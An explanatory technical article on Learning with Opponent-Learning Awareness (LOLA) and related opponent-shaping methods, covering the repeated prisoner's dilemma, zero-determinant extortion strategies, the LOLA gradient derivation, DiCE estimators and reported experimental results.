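# Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), higher-order opponent shaping, and the question of an arms race between them

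## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that learn it, and extortion

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a learning rule for artificial agents that learn alongside other learning agents. Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) as an alternative to the usual practice of treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent predicts how its opponent will learn next and chooses its own behaviour partly to steer that learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping. An "opponent" here is any other agent, including one that the LOLA agent would benefit from cooperating with.

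Opponent shaping might lead to an arms race. If an agent can gain by anticipating a simple learner, a more elaborate agent might gain by anticipating the first one, and a third by anticipating the second, with no obvious place to stop. Foerster and colleagues already asked whether LOLA would have this effect. Most work on the question uses small two-player games, especially the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where exploitation was studied before LOLA. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in that game can exploit a learning opponent without changing its own strategy.

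### The game and its policies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs below, and most later work on opponent shaping kept them. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player's payoff in the table is −2, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. A player's average payoff is therefore −2, minus the rate at which it cooperates, plus twice the rate at which the other does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, call a game with this structure a donation game. A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium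 (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone). Both players then get −2, although both would have got −1 if they had cooperated.

Repetition matters because players can make today's move depend on yesterday's. In the version that Foerster and colleagues studied the game never ends, but each round counts for 0.96 times as much as the round before it. With this discount factor written as γ and the payoff in round t as r_t, the normalised return is

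(1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · r_t.

The factor in front rescales the total to a single round, so endless mutual cooperation gives a normalised return of −1 and endless mutual defection gives −2. A discount of 0.96 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 25 rounds, long enough for retaliation to matter.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its moves. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the opening move and one each for the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move written first. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one player, because for every longer-memory policy there is a memory-one policy that produces exactly the same scores.

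The best-known memory-one policy is tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. Its five probabilities are 1 for the opening and then 1, 0, 1, 0. Robert Axelrod made it famous through his computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and get −1 each, and neither can gain by deviating. The repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, so an agent's payoff depends a good deal on how it learns.

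### Naive learners

A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its policy after playing, and it is worth keeping the two apart: tit-for-tat is a policy, LOLA is a learning rule. The simplest learning rule in this literature is the naive learner. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies (in the simplest case, numbers that fix the five probabilities) and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for player 1's expected return. After each episode the naive learner makes the update

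θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∇_θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient ∇_θ₁ V₁ measures how fast player 1's return rises with each of its own parameters while θ₂ stays constant. Player 2 does the same with V₂. Each computes the best small change against the opponent as it is now, and by the time the change takes effect the opponent has changed too.

Two such learners usually end in mutual defection. Cooperating immediately lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so it can benefit the agent only by changing what the opponent does later. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p after seeing cooperation and q after seeing defection. One cooperative move then raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by p − q, which is worth 2 × 0.96 × (p − q). This exceeds the loss only when p − q is larger than about 0.52. Randomly drawn policies seldom react that strongly,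 so from most starting points both gradients favour defection. As each agent defects more often in every state, its reactions weaken, which further reduces the other's incentive to cooperate. For a policy that always defects, p − q = 0. Because the gradient holds θ₂ constant, neither agent accounts for how its own defection teaches the other to defect. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round.

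Three other games recur in the work on shaping. One is matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Naive learners don't settle there, and their policies keep moving between nearly deterministic ones that the other player can exploit.

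In Chicken, each player either swerves or drives straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses payoffs of 0 each if both swerve and -100 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1. A player that forces its opponents to swerve therefore does well until it meets another that tries to do the same.

The Coin Game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a small grid, three squares by three in the version Lu and colleagues used. A red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two players who take every coin they can reach therefore average zero. The policies in this game are neural networks, and nobody can write the exact return as a formula, which makes the gradients noisy.

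### What an arms race would be

The naive learner has no model of how its opponent learns, so we can call it a learner of order 0. LOLA is of order 1 because it assumes that its opponent is a naive learner and accounts for one of that opponent's learning steps. An agent that assumes it faces LOLA is of order 2, and in general an agent of order n assumes an opponent of order n − 1.

Higher-order agents lead to an arms race only if moving up an order increases an agent's reward. An agent facing a LOLA opponent must earn more with order 2 than with order 1, an agent facing order 2 must earn more with order 3, and so on. The race stops at the first order where this gain vanishes. If the gain never vanishes, both agents could end up better off than naive learners, or they could do each other more damage than naive learners would.

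### Extortion

Press, a computer scientist, and Dyson, a physicist, approached exploitation from the other end. Their exploiter does not learn and has no model of the opponent. It plays one memory-one policy forever, and the policy alone fixes a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate case, with the payoffs above and no discounting, the relation is

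s_X + 2 = χ · (s_Y + 2),

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the opponent's, and χ is an extortion factor greater than 1. The sums s_X + 2 and s_Y + 2 are the players' surpluses over mutual defection. With χ = 3 the extortioner's surplus is always three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson call the wider family "zero-determinant strategies", because their proof works by making a certain determinant vanish.

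An example shows how one player can impose such a relation alone. Suppose χ = 3 and the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after CC or DC and 0 after CD or DD.

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | First surplus minus 3 × second | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | 5/7 | −2/7 |
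| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | 5/7 | +5/7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with the move it has just made, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, since a rate of cooperation cannot go on rising or falling forever. Now, every entry in the last column is exactly one seventh of the entry in the fourth. The fourth column must therefore average zero as well, and that is just the statement that the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's. The argument makes no assumption about the opponent at all. (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the general proof in this form, without determinants.)

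If the opponent cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 5/7 of the rounds and defects in the rest. The opponent gets 5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × (−3) = −11/7, or about −1.57, and the extortioner gets 5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × 0 = −5/7, or about −0.71. Mutual cooperation would give −1 to each.

For other extortion factors χ, the extortioner's chance of cooperating after a cooperative move is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1). At χ = 1 this equals 1 and the policy is tit-for-tat, the fair member of the same family. As χ grows, the chance falls towards 1/2, and the payoffs against a full cooperator tend to −2 for the opponent and −0.5 for the extortioner. In the limit, the opponent gets −2 whatever it does and has no reason to cooperate, so an extortioner has to let the opponent gain something by cooperating.

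These two limits are useful benchmarks for any learner in this game. A player that always defects gets either −2 or 0 each round, so it averages at least −2. A learner that averages less than that would do better by always defecting. The other limit, −0.5, is the most one player can average while the other still averages −2, and reaching it takes an even mixture of CC and DC. If an agent averages more than −0.5, its opponent must be averaging less than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

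### Why a learning opponent gives in

The two payoffs lie on a rising line, so when the opponent improves its own payoff, the extortioner's payoff rises three times as much. Both payoffs are highest when the opponent cooperates fully.

This happens even if the learner starts out defecting in every state, which is where naive learners tend to get stuck with each other. Suppose the learner cooperates once after mutual defection and otherwise keeps defecting. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 in that round. With probability 5/7 the extortioner cooperates in the next round, and the learner, who is defecting again, gains 2. The expected gain is −1 + 10/7 = 3/7, which is positive, so the gradient points away from defection. For a general extortion factor χ the gain is 3/(2χ + 1), so a larger factor also gives the learner a weaker gradient.

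A favourable first step does not guarantee that the learner will reach full cooperation. Press and Dyson had only numerical evidence that it does: in a large number of trials, the learner always reached the full-cooperation payoff. Chen and Zinger later supplied a proof, which Mirani and McAvoy (2021) restate in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. If 2P < S + T < 2R, every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising ends in cooperation with the extortioner. The payoffs here satisfy the condition, since −4 < −3 < −2.

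Mirani and McAvoy also found that outside that range of payoffs, a learner facing an extortioner often gets stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Against fixed memory-one policies that do not enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs, it can get stuck even inside the range. So the learner gives in to extortion partly because extortion enforces such a relationship, and we should not expect every fixed policy to lead a gradient learner where its user wants.

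Discounting changes little. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, proved the corresponding theorem for discount factors above a threshold. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1/2, well below the discount factor of 0.96. With discounting, the first round affects the players' overall payoffs, and an extortioner must defect in it.

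Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, remarks that cooperation reached in this way comes from the opponent's learning rather than its rationality, and that these strategies turned the question of how cooperation emerges into a problem of controlling other agents. This is close to a description of opponent shaping. An opponent-shaping agent trained by Lu and colleagues also learned extortion by itself, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts among other rediscoveries.

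### When the opponent understands

All of this assumes an opponent that adjusts its play only to raise its own payoff. Press and Dyson contrast it with an opponent that has a "theory of mind", meaning one that realises the extortioner could change its policy in response to the opponent's play. Such an opponent can refuse to cooperate, at a cost to both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson point out that this turns the repeated prisoner's dilemma into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Refusal can work only if the extortioner might still change its policy. If the extortioner has fixed its policy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", the opponent gains nothing by refusing.

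The ultimatum arises when only one of the players knows about these strategies. Press and Dyson expected a more hopeful outcome when both do, because the same mathematics lets each player set the other's payoff. For example, a player who always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and half the time after its opponent defects, fixes its opponent's average payoff at −1 per round. A constant cooperator gets −1 in every round, and a constant defector gets 0 in half of the rounds and −2 in the other half. Two players can do this for each other. In an online discussion of the result, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press described the arrangement as an enforceable treaty, because neither player can raise its own payoff by cheating and each can lower the other's as a penalty. This proposal describes what informed players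 might negotiate, but it doesn't give a learning rule that would lead two agents to the treaty.

### Whether extortion lasts

Biologists soon asked whether extortion could survive in an evolving population, where successful strategies multiply and so meet their own kind more often. Two extortioners gain nothing from each other, because if each surplus must be three times the other, both must be zero, and both players get −2. In the simulations of Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortioners helped large populations escape from universal defection, but then lost ground to cooperative strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Extortion survived only in populations of about ten or fewer with their settings. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) similarly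 showed that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless their users can recognise one another. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) showed that evolution favours generous zero-determinant strategies, whose users bear the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation.

One of the evolutionary results bears more directly on learning agents. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also let two separate populations play against each other, like hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither extorted the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts became extortioners and took on average more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting slowly helped the hosts because an extortioner facing a full cooperator can earn even more for a while by switching to permanent defection, but doing so destroys the other side's incentive to cooperate. An extortioner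 that keeps following its own gradient is liable to make that switch.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous, without knowing what they were playing against. Extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as they mathematically must, but earned only about €0.19 to €0.21 per round, while generous programs earned nearly €0.24. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1 cent per round and cost the program about 3 cents.

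Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had had too little time to learn, and that they resented being cheated by what might have been a person. They tested 256 participants, varying the length of the game and whether people knew they faced a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when the game ran for 500 rounds and people knew their opponent was a computer. In that case the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26, where mutual cooperation gives 3. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program's average rose to 3.13. The experiment fits the theory rather well, since people gave in when they had time to learn what raised their payoff and less reason to care about fairness. Fairness doesn't affect a naive learner's choices, and a long training run gives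 it time to learn.

When people play other people, extortion appears mainly when the rules of the game give it an advantage. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, offered some players a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. Extortion-like play appeared and persisted despite the partners' resistance, but it was profitable only because of the bonus. Without a bonus, generous play prevailed. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the advantage was a stronger position in the game. Players in that position earned 27.1 cents if they used it to extort and 22.1 cents if they did not. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort, but succeed only in games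 where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt just breaks down cooperation.

A player can also refuse extortion by following a fixed policy. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by offering an even split. These include generous strategies. In the present game, suppose a generous player always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability 1/5 after its opponent defects. This keeps its own shortfall below −1 at twice the opponent's. Against the extortioner with factor 3, only one pair of payoffs lies on both players' lines, −1.4 for the extortioner and −1.8 for the generous player. If the generous player gave in and always cooperated, the extortioner would get −0.71 and the generous player −1.57. Holding out therefore lowers the generous player's payoff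 by about 0.23 per round and the extortioner's by about 0.69. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own payoff will lower the factor towards 1, and both payoffs will then approach −1. If the extortioner never adjusts, the generous player keeps losing about 0.23 per round.

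## LOLA, 2017 to 2018: differentiating through the opponent's learning step

Press and Dyson's extortioner steers a learner with a fixed policy that its user worked out beforehand. A LOLA agent has to learn its steering policy while its opponent is also learning. Like a naive learner, it takes small gradient steps, but it follows the gradient of a different quantity.

### Deriving the update

A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent as it is now. A LOLA agent climbs

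V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

its return after the opponent's next learning step, Δθ₂. To compute this, the agent needs a guess at the step, and it assumes that the opponent is a naive learner. Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The guess is then

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here η is the learning rate that the LOLA agent assumes its opponent uses, which may differ from the opponent's actual rate. *COLA* (2022) later named η the look-ahead rate.

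The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because player 2's best way to improve depends on how player 1 plays. Player 1 can therefore change what player 2 learns next by changing its own policy.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The last term adds up, over all of the opponent's parameters, how far each one moves times how much player 1 gains per unit of movement. Now differentiate with respect to θ₁. The first term gives the naive gradient. The second is a product, and both of its factors depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two terms. One contains the change in Δθ₂ and the other the change in ∇₂V₁. Foerster and colleagues kept the first of these and dropped the second. With the guess for Δθ₂ put in, their update is

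θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∇₁V₁ + α · η · (∇₁∇₂V₂) · ∇₂V₁.

The factor ∇₂V₁ is the direction in which player 1 would like the opponent's parameters to move. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ contains second derivatives, with a row for each of player 1's parameters and a column for each of player 2's. It measures how the opponent's learning step would change if player 1 changed its policy slightly. Their product is the change in player 1's policy that most improves the opponent's next step for player 1. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, uses two agents, Alice and Bob, and describes the product as a measure of how Alice can alter Bob's learning step to increase her own rewards. Bob can use the same formula with the roles reversed, and the derivation extends to any number of players.

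The dropped term is (∇₁∇₂V₁) · Δθ₂. It adapts player 1's policy to the opponent that player 1 expects to face after the step, taking the step itself as given. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left its effect to future work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restores it. A third version, which *COLA* calls exact LOLA, skips the Taylor expansion and differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. All three updates are called LOLA, but they differ slightly, so a result for one need not hold for the others.

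### A two-number example

Suppose player 1 controls a number x, player 2 controls a number y, and the returns are V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy. The game is zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). The players start at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 1.

In the first case, both players are naive learners. Player 1's gradient is y, which is 0, so x stays at 1. Player 2's gradient is −x, which is −1, so y falls to −0.1. The players are now at (1, −0.1), slightly further from the equilibrium, and with more updates they spiral outward around it. Letcher and colleagues show that the distance grows from every starting point except the equilibrium and at every learning rate, because each round of updates multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α², here 1.01.

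A LOLA agent in player 1's position still has a naive gradient of 0, but ∇₂V₁ = x = 1 and ∇₁∇₂V₂ = −1, so its shaping term is 0.1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1, and x falls to 0.9. Player 2's shaping term is 0, so y falls to −0.1 as before. This puts the players at (0.9, −0.1), closer to the equilibrium. Player 1 reduces x because a large x makes it profitable for player 2 to push y down. If both players keep using LOLA, each round multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.82, and they spiral inwards. Including the dropped term would take them to (0.8, −0.1) on the first step.

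### Prediction without shaping

LOLA was not the first learning rule to use a forecast of the opponent's next step. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that a player should forecast the other's next strategy and then climb its own return against the forecast. In the notation above, their player follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) while holding Δθ₂ constant. To first order this gives

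∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) · Δθ₂,

so it contains the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped and lacks the one that they kept. Letcher and colleagues named this rule LookAhead. They point out that it is in one respect the more accurate of the two. An opponent can't see player 1's new parameters until the following step, so the step it is about to take depends on player 1's current policy. A LOLA agent computes its update as if the opponent would already respond to the new one.

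Zhang and Lesser proved that LookAhead converges to a Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions, if the forecast does not reach too far ahead. This holds even if only one player uses LookAhead and the other uses ordinary gradient ascent. Earlier work had guaranteed only that when both players use ordinary gradient ascent, their average payoffs converge, though their strategies might cycle forever. LookAhead requires the opponent's strategy and gradient, so they also designed a practical approximation that works from the player's own rewards.

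In the two-number example, LookAhead makes the same move as LOLA, to (0.9, −0.1). The two updates are identical whenever V₂ = −V₁, because both extra terms then equal −η · (∇₁∇₂V₁) · ∇₂V₁. We therefore can't use games of pure conflict to test whether shaping adds anything to prediction.

LookAhead and LOLA behave differently in a game where player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and the returns are V₁ = y and V₂ = xy − y²/2. Player 2 does best by setting y equal to x, and player 1 wants y to be as large as possible. Player 1's return does not depend directly on x, so a naive learner never changes x. LookAhead never changes it either, because x makes no difference to player 1 under any fixed forecast of y. A LOLA agent raises x, because a higher x makes player 2 raise y.

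The repeated prisoner's dilemma works in a similar way. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects, while player 2 simply cooperates with probability c in every round. Let p, q and c all start at 0.5, with a look-ahead rate of 0.25. Using the normalised return and a discount factor of 0.96, the three learning rules give player 1 these gradients:

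| Player 1's learning rule | Gradient for p | Gradient for q |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| LookAhead | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| LOLA | +0.48 | −1.44 |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities. LookAhead also lowers both, after forecasting that c will fall to 0.25 because player 1 doesn't yet react to player 2's actions and player 2 therefore gets a higher return by defecting. LOLA adds 0.25 × 2 × 1.92 = 0.96 to the naive gradient for p and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for q. The 2 is the rate at which player 1's return rises with c, and the 1.92 is the rate at which player 2's incentive to cooperate rises with p.

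So the LOLA agent becomes more cooperative after cooperation and less cooperative after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once p − q passes about 0.52, player 2's own gradient pushes it towards cooperation. If the look-ahead rate is below 0.125, however, the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the shaping term, and the LOLA agent lowers p as well.

Letcher and colleagues compared the rules in the full game, averaging over 300 training runs. Their LOLA agents, which used the version that restores the dropped term, mostly learned tit-for-tat, while LookAhead agents and naive learners mostly defected. The comparison between LOLA and LookAhead is fairly clean because their updates differ only by the shaping term.

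### Results in self-play

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA where they could calculate everything exactly. Each agent had a memory-one policy with five parameters. Two such policies turn the repeated game into a Markov chain, a process that jumps between the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD with fixed probabilities. If P is the matrix of those probabilities, p₀ lists the chances of each outcome in the first round and r lists player 1's payoffs, then

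V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. An agent with this formula can compute its gradients and second derivatives without playing a single round. Foerster and colleagues also ran versions that estimated the derivatives from sampled play. They did 50 training runs for each combination of game and method, always pairing an agent with another of the same kind.

| Both agents use | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: average return | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: standard deviation of return |
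|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive learning, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

On the scale from mutual defection (−2) to mutual cooperation (−1), exact LOLA agents obtained 94% of the possible gain and sampled ones 83%. The percentages for tit-for-tat are harder to interpret. Foerster and colleagues describe them as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat, but they can't be the share of pairs that ended up cooperating, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, naive learners would have averaged about −1.8 instead of −1.98. The returns and the learned policies are better evidence. In most runs, LOLA agents cooperated in the first round and then copied the other agent's previous move.

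Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to reciprocate, each pursuing only its own return. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich, who trained one policy to cooperate and another to defect, then wrote a rule for switching between them.

The result has held up well for policies this simple. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Lu and colleagues ran LOLA 20 times at each of several levels of reward for cooperation. With tuned settings, LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run where the payoffs made a genuine dilemma, and naive learning never did. Their criterion was somewhat lenient, since an agent could count as playing tit-for-tat while cooperating up to 65% of the time after a defection. LOLA did much worse when a neural network encoded the policy. Foerster is an author of both this study and the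 one by Letcher and colleagues, so neither is a fully independent replication.

In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled at the equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that if it exploits its opponent's bias, it will raise its return now but make itself easier to exploit after the opponent's next step. This explanation seems right, but matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, where LOLA and LookAhead coincide, so the result is little evidence about shaping in particular.

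### The tournament

A LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner, but it may face other kinds. Foerster and colleagues therefore entered exact LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, in which each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Two were Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience. One considered only its own actions, and the other considered both players' actions. The third, policy hill-climbing, gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. The fourth was WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), a variant of policy hill-climbing that learns quickly when losing and cautiously when winning.

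LOLA earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. Foerster and colleagues conclude from the prisoner's dilemma result that LOLA successfully shaped the other algorithms. The evidence is indirect, because an average over opponents doesn't show which of them changed their behaviour or how. The result does show that LOLA's false assumption about how its opponents learned did not hurt its return much in this game.

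### Estimating the derivatives from play

When the return has no exact formula, as in the Coin Game, agents must estimate its gradient by playing. The standard method is the policy gradient. An agent plays a batch of episodes, then adjusts its parameters to make the actions that preceded high returns more likely. To estimate the gradient, it multiplies each return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions that led to it, and averages the results over the batch.

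LOLA also needs the matrix of second derivatives. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions taken, and r₂,t is player 2's reward in round t, Foerster and colleagues show that

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r₂,t · (Σ_{l≤t} ∇₁ log π₁,l) · (Σ_{l≤t} ∇₂ log π₂,l)ᵀ ].

Here E stands for the average over many episodes. The formula multiplies each of player 2's rewards by two sums, one over player 1's actions up to that round and one over player 2's. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies a lot between episodes because it multiplies two noisy sums. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes and kept both policies fixed within each batch.

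*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) made this easier by addressing a problem with the software used to train neural networks. The software differentiates formulas automatically, but a sampled return has no formula that shows how the parameters influenced the sampling. Programmers therefore gave the software a substitute formula whose first derivative was right on average. Its second derivative can be wrong, because the substitute treats some quantities as constants even though they depend on the parameters. In a simple example from the paper, the true second derivative is −4 and the substitute gives −2.

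The solution was to multiply each reward by the factor

exp(τ − ⊥(τ)),

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that influenced the reward, and ⊥ tells the software to treat what follows as a constant. The two parts cancel, so the factor always equals exp(0) = 1 and leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative, however, is the gradient of τ times the same factor. That gradient is exactly the weight that the policy gradient needs, and since the factor survives each differentiation, the method gives correct estimates of second, third and higher derivatives too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, estimates from 100,000 samples had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact gradients and 0.97 with the exact second derivatives.

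With this estimator, LOLA no longer needs the Taylor expansion. A LOLA-DiCE agent simulates its opponent's learning instead:

1. It plays a batch of simulated episodes against a copy of the opponent.
2. It updates the copy as a naive learner would update itself.
3. It repeats these two steps for as many look-ahead steps as it wants.
4. It plays another batch against the updated copy, and differentiates its own return back through the whole process.

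LOLA-DiCE includes the dropped term automatically and can look several learning steps ahead, while the original LOLA could look only one step ahead. In five training runs with batches of 64 episodes, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The original LOLA showed no stable learning with batches that small.

Sampling still caused problems. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the first estimator, among other drawbacks, had to use sampled returns. The improved version can instead use a learned estimate of future reward, which adds some bias but reduces the noise. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) found another bias that remains even when the derivative estimates are correct. A LOLA-DiCE agent's return depends non-linearly on its opponent's next step, so a noisy estimate of that step makes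 the gradient wrong on average, even if the estimated step is right on average. Their upper bound on this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the number of look-ahead steps.

Liu and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with ten random seeds. LOLA-DiCE failed when it estimated the opponent's step from 128 samples and succeeded with 1,024. Reusing reweighted samples from earlier updates also improved its performance. The original LOLA-DiCE experiments had worked with batches of 64, so the number of samples needed evidently varies with the set-up.

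### When the opponent's parameters are hidden

So far the LOLA agent has had access to θ₂, the opponent's actual parameters. Real opponents rarely offer this, and an adversary has good reason to hide them. Foerster and colleagues therefore let the agent infer them from behaviour. It looks for the parameters under which the opponent's observed actions would have been most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σ_t log π_θ₂(a₂,t | s_t),

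where s_t is the situation in round t and a₂,t is what the opponent did in it. The agent then uses θ̂₂ in the LOLA update in place of θ₂. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent refits the model to the latest data as training goes on.

Enough observations give a good estimate of a policy's parameters when they are just five probabilities, but not when the policy is a neural network, because many different sets of network parameters produce the same behaviour. For example, rearranging the units in a layer changes the parameters but leaves every action the same. So an inferred model can predict the opponent's actions correctly and still be wrong about how the opponent's parameters will change as it learns.

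Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in the Coin Game, using recurrent neural networks (which carry memory from one move to the next) and ten training runs per method. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. With inferred parameters, the figure was about 60% and training was less stable.

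The difference in score is larger than the difference in matching coins. Under the Coin Game's scoring, if a fraction f of the coins match, the players' combined score per coin is 1 − 2(1 − f), or 2f − 1. This is 0 for indiscriminate collection, 0.6 when 80% of the coins match and 0.2 when 60% do. The agents with inferred parameters therefore obtained about a fifth of the possible gain from cooperating, and those with full access about three fifths.

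Later work casts doubt on these figures. According to the appendix of *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the original Coin Game code contained bugs that make the results irreproducible. One bug always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it at the same time. In a corrected version of the game, Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA-DiCE agents soon learned to defect all the time, and that further training was highly unstable. Seven other look-ahead rates gave similar results. They used LOLA-DiCE rather than the original estimator, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the evidence that LOLA produces cooperation is much stronger for the repeated prisoner's dilemma than for the Coin Game.

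### What the method costs

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's parameters, or a differentiable model of them. It also needs the opponent's rewards, since ∇₂V₂ is the gradient of the opponent's return. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes the need for such a model as the crucial shortcoming of LOLA and its early successors, because learning one from interaction may often be computationally infeasible.

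The second derivatives also require a lot of computation. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that LOLA worked best with large batches and complete episodes, and so used a lot of memory and computation. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* identifies the second-derivative term as the main source of difficulty, and describes how a later method, Advantage Alignment, did without it.

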